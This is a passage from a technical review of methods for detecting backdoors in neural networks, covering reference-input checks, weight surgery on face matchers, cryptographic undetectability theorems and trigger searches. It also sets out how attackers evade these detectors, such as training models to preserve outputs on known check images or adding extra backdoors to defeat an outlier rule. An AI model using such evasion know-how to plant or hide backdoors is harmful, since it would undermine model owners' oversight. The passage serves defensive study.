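PublicCheck also used two images to detect more than 93% of the backdoors in a five-layer digit reader, and it detected almost all of those in a VGG-16 face classifier. Wang and colleagues report that randomly chosen images detected only 10% to 20% of the same kinds of attack. They found that PublicCheck's detection rates were higher on larger networks and on tasks with more classes. They attribute this to more complicated decision boundaries, which give the method more places to put its images. A small ten-class model is therefore likely to need more images than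 a large one.

The targeted attack was the hardest for IBSF to detect because it changes so little. A single image detected it 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. If detections were independent across images, an owner would need 11 images with K = 2, or 5 with K = 10, for 99% detection. Bai and colleagues report that IBSF with K = 10 detected 2.32 times as many of these alterations as PublicCheck, which puts PublicCheck's rate at about 28%. With five images, PublicCheck and the 2019 method still missed some targeted attacks.

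Bai and colleagues also tested BadNets and Trojan backdoors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner, 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images and 8 on ImageNet, and a tenth of the retraining images carried it. Against Trojan attacks, a single IBSF image at K = 2 did slightly worse than one from the 2019 method, by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on GTSRB. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the Trojan attack heavily changing the last layer, because the 2019 method builds its images to be sensitive to changes in that layer. At K = 10, IBSF did better by up to 16.7% and 18.5% respectively.

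For *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues ran the competing methods against the same attacks on ImageNet, with one image per test. The second column of results is headed "T-Attack", which presumably means the targeted attack.

| Method | Backdoor | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| PublicCheck | 82.4% | 65.2% |
| MiSentry | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| IBSF, K = 2 | 84.9% | 75.6% |
| IBSF, K = 10 | 91.2% | 91.5% |
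| SDBF, K = 2 | 88.7% | 81.5% |
| SDBF, K = 10 | 93.3% | 92.7% |

IBSF at K = 10 beats SDBF at K = 2, so placing images where ten classes meet matters more here than placing them near steep boundaries. When both use K = 10, SDBF leads by only 2.1 and 1.2 percentage points. If these tests used as few altered models as the IBSF tests did, a lead that small is weak evidence that SDBF is better.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

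All these backdoors were made with well-known methods, and the tests leave out several attacks described earlier. One is the Rowhammer backdoor of Li, Meng and colleagues, which needs a single flipped bit. The IBSF tests included single bit flips, but only the most damaging ones. The Rowhammer backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.06%. If the same share of ordinary images changed label, a random sample would need about 7,700 images for a 99% chance of detecting the backdoor. The true share may be higher, and sensitive inputs might change label far more often than ordinary ones, but no published test has measured either rate.

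The tests also leave out weight surgery on face-matching networks, the cryptographic backdoors discussed below, and models that an attacker prepares before the owner records the outputs so that one later bit flip completes the backdoor. The IBSF tests use only a corner patch as the trigger, and not others such as a pair of glasses or a faint pattern across the whole picture. A different trigger wouldn't affect the reference inputs directly, but the model may have to change more or less to learn it, which could change the size of the side effect.

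### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't show why the model's answers changed. In the ImageNet tests, a single SDBF image at K = 10 detected 93.3% of backdoored models, 94.7% of quantized ones and 95.4% of pruned ones. An owner who thought a backdoor and cost-saving compression were equally likely before the check should still think them about equally likely after an alarm.

The new labels are poor evidence of the attacker's target class. Sensitive inputs lie where particular classes are nearly tied, so when a label changes, the new one is usually another of those classes, whatever the tampering was. If many varied images all changed to the same class, that class would be worth checking first, but none of the tests of these four methods measured how often such a pattern correctly identifies the target. The images are even weaker evidence of the trigger, which appears in none of them,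 so finding it takes a separate search.

The size of the deviation doesn't show how dangerous a backdoor is either. The Trojan attack changed the face recogniser's output on a fifth of ordinary photographs, while the Rowhammer backdoor barely affected accuracy even though it almost always worked.

### Weight surgery in face-matching networks

Some face recognisers turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and measure the distance between two embeddings instead of choosing from a list of names. If the distance is below a set value, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. Engineers call a network that compares pairs this way a Siamese network. Border controls use such systems to compare a traveller with a passport photograph.

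Zehavi and Shamir described weight surgery on face recognition networks in 2023. The attacker needs a few photographs of the chosen people and changes only the weights of the final linear layer, without retraining. A merge makes the network accept two different people as the same person, while a shatter makes it fail to match two photographs of one person. The chosen person's face is the trigger, so nobody has to wear or hold anything.

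Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, developed a detector for this attack that doesn't need a trusted original. It relies on the fact that surgery leaves the earlier layers alone. In FaceNet, the network they used, the last non-linear layer could already tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99% accuracy. The detector compares the judgement of that layer with the judgement of the final layer:

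1. The defender takes 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, and measures the cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two lists of numbers) for each pair at both layers.
2. At each layer, the defender fits one normal curve to the same-person distances and another to the different-person distances.
3. For a new pair, the defender reads off the heights of the two curves at the measured distance, $p_{\text{same}}$ and $p_{\text{diff}}$, and calculates a score for each layer:

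$$r = \frac{p_{\text{diff}}}{p_{\text{same}} + p_{\text{diff}}}$$

4. If the scores at the two layers differ by at least a threshold γ, the detector flags the pair.

Suppose surgery has merged Ana and Ben. Given a photograph of each, the earlier layer might score the pair 0.99, which strongly suggests different people, and the final layer might score it 0.02. The difference of 0.97 is close to the maximum of 1. For an honest pair, the layers usually agree and the difference is near 0. The defender uses only honest pairs to set the threshold γ for a chosen false alarm rate.

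Khan and colleagues tested 1,000 networks with one merged pair of people and another 1,000 with four shattered people each. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% of honest pairs, the detector flagged 95.6% of the merged pairs and 92.0% of the shattered people. A border post that makes 10,000 honest comparisons a day would get about ten false alarms. Cutting the rate to 0.01% would reduce that to about one, and the detector would still flag 92.5% of merged pairs.

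Shattering is harder to detect because it moves photographs of one person apart by very different amounts, sometimes not far enough to stand out. The detector is also weaker on people who look alike, since the earlier layer doesn't separate them clearly either. It fails if the attacker changes the earlier layers as well. An attack on many people is noticeable even without the detector, because it makes the network less accurate on everyone else. Merging 40 pairs lowered accuracy on unaffected pairs from 99.8% to 89.8%.

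This detector and the reference-input check have different uses. The detector needs access to the network's internals and reacts only to a photograph of an affected person, but it then identifies who is affected. Khan and colleagues point out that a hash can't do that. A hash also can't help if a third party has legitimately fine-tuned the last layer and no earlier hash exists.

An owner with a trusted original could also run a reference-input check on a face matcher. The embedding is the last layer's weight matrix W multiplied by the earlier layer's output h, apart from any later rescaling, so replacing W with W′ changes the embedding by (W′ − W)h. This change is zero only for photographs whose h has no component in the altered directions. If the service returns embeddings, a few ordinary faces should therefore reveal the altered weights. If it returns only "match" or "no match", the owner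 needs pairs of photographs whose embedding distance is very close to the cut-off. Khan and colleagues did not test either version of the check.

### Backdoors with no side effect

Suppose a deployed model gives exactly the same output as the trusted original for every input without the trigger. If no reference input contains the trigger, the deviation is zero. The model then passes at any alarm threshold above zero, with any number of reference images, even if the service returns full probabilities.

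An attacker who controls the software around the model can achieve this with a few lines of code that return the target label if the trigger is present and otherwise pass the image to the untouched network. The weights file would also still match its hash. Doing this by changing only the weights is harder, and the test results above suggest that the standard recipes don't come close to achieving it.

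Random images could contain the trigger by chance. If one natural image in a million contains it and the backdoor has no side effects, the change rate is 0.000001, and the query-count formula gives about 4.6 million images for 99% detection, which would take 53 days at one query a second. An attacker can also pick a much rarer trigger. In Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, a different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor, so even a large collection of photographs of people in sunglasses might not have contained the trigger.

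The ResNet20 in the IBSF tests has about 270,000 weights, but ten reference images with ten scores each give at most 100 numbers to match. For small changes to the weights, matching each number adds one linear equation, so to a first approximation the weights can move in at least about 269,900 independent directions without changing any of the scores. Recorded labels constrain the weights even less. Each label requires only that one score stay above the other nine, so if no two scores are exactly tied, every weight can move a little in any direction without changing the labels.

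Ten images are enough to detect most standard backdoor attacks, as the detection rates above show. An attacker who doesn't know the images can't deliberately choose weight changes that preserve the model's outputs on them, and retraining for another purpose will usually change some of those outputs. The number of images matters when the attacker knows which ones are used.

Bai and colleagues tried this with IBSF on CIFAR-10. They gave the attacker 1,000 sensitive inputs, and the attacker installed a BadNets backdoor while training the model to keep its labels on those images. Detection with the known images gradually fell to 0%. Even matching all ten scores on 1,000 images imposes only 10,000 equations, which leaves a model with 270,000 weights plenty of freedom. Detection fell by only about 10% on another 1,000 images that were built in the same way but unknown to the attacker. The attacker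 had removed the side effect on the known images, but it remained almost everywhere else. The result covers one network and images with K = 2 and K = 6. A more determined attacker could train on far more images or penalise every departure from the original model's outputs, and nobody has shown how much of the side effect would survive.

Better images or a lower threshold can't expose a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner recorded the reference outputs, because the backdoor causes no deviation from them.

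### What the undetectability theorems cover

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are, in a precise sense, impossible to detect. How each theorem applies to this check depends on whether it assumes the defender has a trusted original model to compare with.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, whatever the training procedure, an attacker can turn any classifier into one with a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. Without it, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, except with negligible probability. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes only that one-way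 functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

This theorem does concern comparison with a trusted original, and it rules out an efficient way for the owner to find reference inputs that expose the backdoor. Such an input is one on which the two models differ, and any efficient method of finding one, whether by random sampling, following gradients or searching for boundaries, would break the cryptography. This holds even if the defender can read the complete backdoored model while searching.

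A defender who can inspect the model's code and weights may still be able to see that something is wrong, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor's machinery from such inspection. Comparing the files or their hashes would also reveal it. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for owners who can only query the model, and they are the people most likely to rely on reference inputs.

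Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into one that is a layer deeper and similar in size, gives the same output for every input, and has weights that don't change under further training by gradient descent. The conversion changes the model without moving any decision boundary. This weakens an argument behind sensitive inputs, the claim by Bai and colleagues in the IBSF paper that tampering inevitably alters the boundary. The conversion is harmless by itself, but an attacker can use it to keep a backdoor in place when the customer fine-tunes the model.

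Their white-box theorem covers a defender who can read every weight, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks. These networks have one hidden layer with cosine activations. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights, a method known as random Fourier features. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, then no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. The attacker needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of an input's d numbers, where ε can be any positive constant. A similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy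 variables.

In the white-box theorem, the defender gets one network, with no trusted original to compare it against, and has to decide whether its trainer was honest. Two honest training runs with different random numbers produce different networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoored network will agree with any particular honest one. If an attacker replaced a model whose outputs the owner had recorded with such a backdoored network, a reference-input check could well detect the swap, just as it could detect replacement with another honestly trained network.

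Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random Gaussian matrix to produce a smaller number m of outputs, and training never changes that matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
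- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values of an ordinary picture.

This backdoor also has a different effect from the others in this section. The attacker holds a secret list of numbers z, and adding z to any input x produces a clearly different input with almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a face recogniser, but it doesn't directly send images with a trigger to a chosen class. In a demonstration on pictures of clothes, the outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than the outputs for two ordinary ankle boots.

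Their main theorem has two parts. The probability distributions of honest and backdoored networks, including all the weights, differ by at most

$$\varepsilon = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

in total variation distance, which limits the advantage that any test can have in telling them apart. The backdoor's strength is at least

$$\tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}\right)$$

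where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances, and the tildes hide logarithmic factors. Strength means the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can produce, divided by the largest gap that the attacker gets by adding z. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, so the attacker gains an enormous advantage while a test gains at most a modest one, apart from the hidden factors.

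The limit on detection needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power, which is what "statistically undetectable" means. The 2022 guarantee is weaker because it covers only efficient algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues do need an assumption to show that outsiders can't produce such pairs. They rely on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many equations that each contain a small error. They also note that an outsider without the key can find stronger examples in the 2022 cosine networks than the backdoor provides.

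Like the 2022 white-box theorem, this one applies to a customer who receives a finished model from a trainer and has no trusted original to compare it with. Even the first outputs this customer records would come from the backdoored network. Most image classifiers don't meet the theorem's conditions, because training normally adjusts the first layer along with the others.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. The limit applies when the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training data, as in BadNets. A defender who can read the model and has as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the training procedure that taught it to the model. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install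 it by poisoning either. The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, but the experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the other theorems, which assume an attacker who tampers with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples with and without the trigger, but a reference-input check supplies only examples without it.

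## Testing a model when no trusted original exists

A customer who receives a finished model has no trusted original to compare it with, and so needs either another reference or a test that requires no comparison. The undetectability theorems rule out a test that works on every network, so each substitute relies on an assumption about how attackers behave.

| Substitute for the recorded outputs | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
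|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Class scores, or weights for the strongest version | The training data and the exact training recipe |
| Class frequencies in the training data | Raw predictions | Clean images and honest class counts |
| The previous version of the model | Internal values of both versions | A clean previous version and its training data |
| A search for the trigger | Class probabilities or weights | Some images and a guess at the trigger's form |
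| Screening of incoming images | Labels or probabilities | A place between the users and the model |

### Training other models for comparison

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the data and the training recipe, and the company returns a model. The authority also trains its own clean and backdoored models on trusted machines, and checks whether the company's model is close enough to the clean ones.

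Some tests that don't need a trusted original look for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a kind of picture rather than an added pattern. For example, an attacker might add photographs of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to the training data. The finished model recognises horses as accurately as before, but it also classifies fruit and vegetables as horses.

Comparing separately trained models is much harder than comparing a model with an exact copy, because two untampered training runs produce different networks. Berta and colleagues cite work by Cao and others, who found that changing only the random start moves the decision boundaries a long way. An image on one clean model's boundary may be far from any boundary of another, so the sensitive inputs described earlier are useless here.

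Models can also disagree on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 models in this study were about 94% accurate. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so two of these could give different labels to as many as 12% of test images. The backdoor in Le Merrer and Trédan's digit reader changed the labels of about 5%, and normal variation could easily hide a side effect of that size.

The authority's test works as follows.

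1. Train 14 clean models with different random seeds, and 14 poisoned ones. For each poisoned model, pick a class at random and add images from an unrelated category to it.
2. Choose a set of images and run two models on them. For each image, compare the lists of class scores before the softmax, $z^1$ and $z^2$, by their cosine distance:

$$d = 1 - \frac{z^1 \cdot z^2}{\lVert z^1\rVert\,\lVert z^2\rVert}$$

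3. Take the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the two models. It is large when the models agree on most images and differ sharply on a few.
4. Score the company's model by its median distance from the clean models.
5. Raise the alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that the authority has calibrated on its own 28 models.

Berta and colleagues tried five distances, and cosine distance was the most reliable. It ignores differences in overall confidence. If one model gives Ana, Ben and Chloe scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and another gives them 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, the cosine distance is zero, although Ana's probability rises from 0.66 to 0.86.

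The threshold maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. The next table gives J with each of the 28 models treated in turn as the company's model and the threshold calculated from the other 27. Adversarial training trains a model on images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead it, so that it learns to resist them.

| Images used for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
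|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test images altered to mislead the model | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Images generated from the model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Random pixels | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes. A J of 0.86 means two mistakes in 28. Ordinary test images worked as well as any other inputs. Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order a model with adversarial training, because the comparison works better on such models.

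Fourteen clean models are a small sample for setting a threshold. Even if all 14 pass, the false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%, by the earlier formula for a clean result. J also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed backdoors. An authority that would have to accuse a company in public can choose a criterion that penalises false alarms more heavily.

The test was much weaker on faces. With ordinary training on photographs of 100 people, J was 0.50 for test images and 0.71 for training images, the best of the five sets. An authority can avoid this problem by testing a company on a different task, but a customer who needs a face recogniser can't.

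A company that knows the method can try to defeat it. Berta and colleagues simulated this by training a clean model, then training a backdoored one to reproduce its scores on ordinary images. This removes much of the side effect that test images rely on. To counter this, they used the generated images in the third row of the table. For each class, they searched for images that the model confidently assigned to that class but that produced activations in its later layers unlike those of normal class members. For a model that had learned to classify fruit as horses, the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

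On a group of 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of them disguised in this way, the generated images gave an average J of 0.68 and test images gave 0.39, both with a pool of 28 reference models. Enlarging the pool to 180 models raised these figures only to 0.72 and 0.48. A J of 0.72 means seven mistakes in 50 models. Generating the images requires the company's weights, so a customer who can only query the model has to use test images instead.

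Unlike recorded outputs, the method can expose a backdoor that entered during training. It costs about 100 times as much as training one model, but the authority can reuse the pool as long as the task stays secret. It can't test a model trained on the company's private data, because the authority couldn't train comparable models. It may also flag a model if the company cut costs by training it for less time than agreed. A company that suspects it is being tested can deliver a clean model to the authority and a backdoored one to its next customer.

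### Comparing predictions with the training data

A customer who can't train other models may still know how often each class appeared in the training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, use these frequencies to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. (This is a different team from the one behind PublicCheck.)

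A detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression. DistScan uses the candidates from before this removal. It assumes that a clean detector's candidates roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data, and that training a backdoor into the detector distorts the candidates' class frequencies even when no trigger is present.

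The tester runs the detector on clean images, discards candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. Let $B$ be the resulting shares and $R$ the shares in the training data. The deviation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(B, R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \ln\frac{B_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{B_c + R_c}{2}$$

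Suppose 70% of the objects in the training data were cars, 20% pedestrians and 10% traffic signs, but the detector's candidates are 60% cars, 20% pedestrians and 20% signs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.010. It stays finite even if the detector never predicts some class, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 72 clean object detectors and 216 with backdoors that affect the whole scene. The triggers made a detector miss every object, report objects throughout the image that weren't there, or assign every object the wrong class. On average, DistScan classified 97.0% of the models correctly. Across the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector, its detection rate ranged from 83% to 100%, and it raised no false alarms in 11 of them.

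These figures are optimistic because Wang and colleagues set each threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. A customer with one unknown detector would have to set the threshold using clean detectors alone. A fairer measure is the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was at least 0.91 in every combination. On 360 further models, which included backdoors that affect individual objects and two more types of detector, the average AUROC fell to 0.87.

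Other settings matter as much as the threshold. Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors, classifies small regions of a picture, and Wang and colleagues tested it using cropped pictures of single objects. With whole pictures from the same dataset, accuracy fell from 96% to 68%. On a dataset with 80 classes, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%. Anyone testing an unfamiliar type of detector will probably need clean and backdoored examples of it to find settings that work.

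DistScan doesn't need the model's weights, but most services return only the final boxes, so the customer has to ask for the raw candidates. The class counts usually come from the supplier too, who could falsify them to match the backdoored model's predictions instead of the real training data.

When DistScan raises an alarm, the classes that deviate give the customer better evidence of the attack's target than the changed labels of sensitive inputs do. Attacks with a target class made the detector predict that class more often, and attacks that hide a class made it predict that class less often. However, a backdoor that moves predictions between classes without changing each class's total would cause no deviation.

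### Comparing one version with the next

Some owners had a trusted original but have since updated it with data they can't fully vouch for, such as pictures sent in by users. The update makes the old recorded outputs obsolete. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) measure whether the update changed the model's internals more than clean updates normally do.

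Their method, MIST, needs access to the internal values of both versions, the original clean training data and a clean test set. The owner first finds out what clean updates look like:

1. Split the clean training data in half at random. Train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this 15 times to get 15 clean updates.
2. Run the test images through the model before and after each update. For all the images that the model assigns to a given class, collect the values in the last convolutional layer and make a histogram of them.
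3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the old and new histograms. A model with ten classes gives ten distances for each update.
4. Calculate the average μ of these lists of distances, and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and which classes tend to move together.

The owner then measures the same distances, $x$, for the real update and combines them in a squared Mahalanobis distance:

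$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

If the classes varied independently, this would be the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. The alarm threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class, or 29.6 for ten classes. An update would reach that threshold if every class moved about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, or if only one class moved about 5.4.

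This threshold's theoretical false alarm rate of 0.1% depends on the distances being normally distributed with a known average and covariance, but the owner estimates both from only 15 updates. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, 15 updates are too few to calculate an invertible covariance, so Pasini and colleagues use a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler one. An owner should therefore treat 0.1% as nominal and measure the actual false alarm rate on further clean updates.

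In tests with eight kinds of backdoor, MIST classified 95% of updates correctly. Its accuracy was 100% for traffic signs, 98% for CIFAR-10, 95% for house numbers and 86% for faces, and most of the mistakes were missed backdoors. Three methods that examine a model without an earlier version, and so use less information, scored 64% to 75% on average. When the model had already had one extra clean update, MIST's average fell to 89% because the measured distances included more harmless change. The owner can avoid some of this loss by checking every update against the previous version and recalibrating from time to time.

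MIST can find a backdoor that arrived with an authorised update, whereas a check against the old outputs would confuse the backdoor with the update itself. MIST still uses only clean images, so it relies on the backdoor changing how the network processes those images internally, instead of changing their labels. It also assumes that the previous version was clean. Its 15 practice updates use the same kind of data as the original training set, so a real update that adds night pictures to a model trained on daytime pictures could change the model more and cause a false alarm.

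### Searching for the trigger

All the methods above look for a side effect on clean images. A customer can instead search for the trigger by looking for one change that, when applied to many different images, makes the model give them all the same label. This search requires no other model and could expose even a backdoor without side effects.

Neural Cleanse (2019) established this approach. It takes each class in turn and uses the model's gradients to find the smallest patch that sends clean images to that class. In a clean model, every class should need a fairly large patch. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so its target class needs a much smaller one. Neural Cleanse compares each patch size $s_c$ with the median over all classes:

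$$A_c = \frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2 counts as a backdoor target.

For example, suppose nine classes need patches of 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 65, 66 and 70 pixels and the tenth needs 12. The median is 61.5 and the MAD is 3.5, so the tenth class has an index of 9.5. If the attacker had installed a backdoor for every class and all ten patches were between 10 and 14 pixels, none would stand out.

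The outlier rule also fails for triggers that aren't small patches or that work on only one class of image. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Neural Cleanse, most of them from an earlier comparison. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 90% of backdoors triggered by a patch that works on any image, 13% of those triggered by a colour filter, and 7% of those triggered by a patch that works on only one class, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

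DeBackdoor doesn't need gradients, so customers can use it on a model they can only query, if the model returns class probabilities. The customer chooses a template for the trigger, such as a patch, a pattern blended into the whole picture, or a slight warping of the picture. The search then runs as follows for each class.

1. Start with a random trigger of the chosen type and apply it to 32 clean images.
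2. Measure how well it works.
3. Change the trigger slightly, for instance by moving a patch or altering one of its pixels, and measure again.
4. Keep the new trigger if it works better. Sometimes keep it even if it works worse, but less and less often as the search goes on. This technique, simulated annealing, stops the search from getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 10,000 times.

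Counting the labels that change would be too coarse for step 2, because a small improvement often changes none of them. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed success rate. For each image $x$, let δ(x) be the target class's lead over the strongest other class, which is negative if the target is behind. Over $b$ images, the rate is

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_x \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

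A large λ makes this almost the same as counting labels, and a small one makes it smoother. The model counts as backdoored if the best trigger scores above 95%, because attackers generally want a trigger that works at least that often.

Popovic and colleagues define the lead as a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and recommend a λ of 0.6. With that formula, the smoothed rate can't exceed 65%, yet they report values of 99.9%, so their experiments must have measured the lead on a wider scale, such as percentage points or raw scores. A customer can avoid the problem by using the smoothed rate only to guide the search and counting labels at the end. With 32 images, a 95% threshold allows one failure.

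A fixed threshold of 95% also misses backdoors that DeBackdoor's scores can distinguish. One attack, LIRA, adds faint noise that differs for each image. The scores perfectly separated models with this backdoor from clean ones. But on traffic signs, in the version of the attack that sends each class to a different target, the backdoored models averaged only 59%, compared with 10% for the clean ones. At least a third of the backdoored models must have scored below 95% and passed. A threshold of 30% might have caught them, but it would have flagged clean models in a search for warping triggers, where clean traffic-sign models averaged 47%. The threshold therefore has to depend on the template, and setting it requires clean models of a similar kind.

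Some clean models also have triggers, which can cause false alarms. In a public competition that Popovic and colleagues used as a test, the patches on handwritten digits could be as large as 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 picture. A patch that size in the middle of the picture can turn almost any digit into an 8. The AUROC fell to 0.90 on these models, compared with 1.00 on the other datasets. Limiting the patch size reduces these false alarms, but the search may then miss a backdoor with a large trigger.

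Most classes took about a minute or less on one graphics card. Over a query interface, 10,000 steps with 32 images each would require 320,000 queries per class, which would take nearly four days at one query a second. The method is therefore better suited to a sealed program that the customer can run locally than to a remote service that charges for each query.

Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which recognises the kinds of attack in its database. The method can miss a trigger unlike any of its templates, although training a backdoor sometimes creates simpler triggers as a by-product, and the search may find one of those. The method also detected every model with a backdoor triggered by a natural feature, a green meadow behind a ram. Trigger searches won't necessarily find other semantic backdoors, though. When Berta and colleagues ran K-Arm, a search for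 small triggers, on their fruit-and-horse type of model, its J never exceeded 0.36. A blended pattern can probably imitate a meadow, but a small patch can't make a picture of a car look like one of fruit.

### CLIP-Inspector and the limits of an outlier rule

A customer who has the weights can search much faster. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines CLIP, a widely used model that classifies a picture by matching it with written class names. Some companies adapt CLIP for customers by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small additional network that adjusts the wording of the class names to each picture. A dishonest company can put a backdoor in that small network, and comparing the main model with the public original would not reveal it.

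CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern δ over the whole picture that changes no colour value by more than 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. It uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures of unrelated things. For each candidate class $c$, it follows the gradients for 32 steps to increase the average lead of that class's score $l_c$ over its strongest competitor:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c} l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

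On one type of backdoor, patterns found this way worked on 91% of pictures, compared with 78% for patterns found by maximising the target's score alone. The success rate fell by 5 to 10% with 500 pictures instead of 1,000, and by more than half with 100.

A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low final loss (the negative of the average lead). CLIP-Inspector converts both figures into standard deviations from the average over all classes, then subtracts the loss figure from the success figure. It standardises the results again and raises the alarm if the highest is at least 2. Because this compares the model's classes with each other, the customer needs no other models to set the threshold.

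Jindal and colleagues tested 40 backdoored and 10 clean models with up to 50 candidate classes each. They classified 47 correctly, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. The AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.50 for Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches and couldn't detect these faint patterns. The false alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate, because one false alarm in ten clean models is compatible with a true rate of almost 40%. All three mistakes were on tasks where CLIP distinguished poorly between the classes, such as types of aircraft.

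The strictness of a two-standard-deviation threshold depends on the number of classes. None of n standardised values can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four classes, so CLIP-Inspector can never flag a four-class model, even one with an obvious backdoor. With 50 classes, the threshold may instead cause false alarms. If a clean model's scores were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed 2 about 68% of the time. Real scores evidently exceed 2 less often, since nine of the ten clean models passed, but a customer with hundreds of classes should recalibrate the threshold. Jindal and colleagues recommend doing this with a few clean and backdoored models if they are available.

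An attacker can also evade the rule by adding more backdoors. If $m$ of $n$ classes are equally strong targets and the others are all alike, each target scores √((n − m)/m). With 50 classes, each target scores exactly 2 when there are 10 targets but only 1.88 when there are 11, so a model with 11 passes. DeBackdoor prevents this by checking each class's success rate against a fixed limit.

Jindal and colleagues tested a different evasion, in which the attacker trains the model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. The search still detected the backdoor reliably, and the evasion reduced the real trigger's success rate from 98% to 64%. They didn't test semantic triggers.

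### Screening each incoming image

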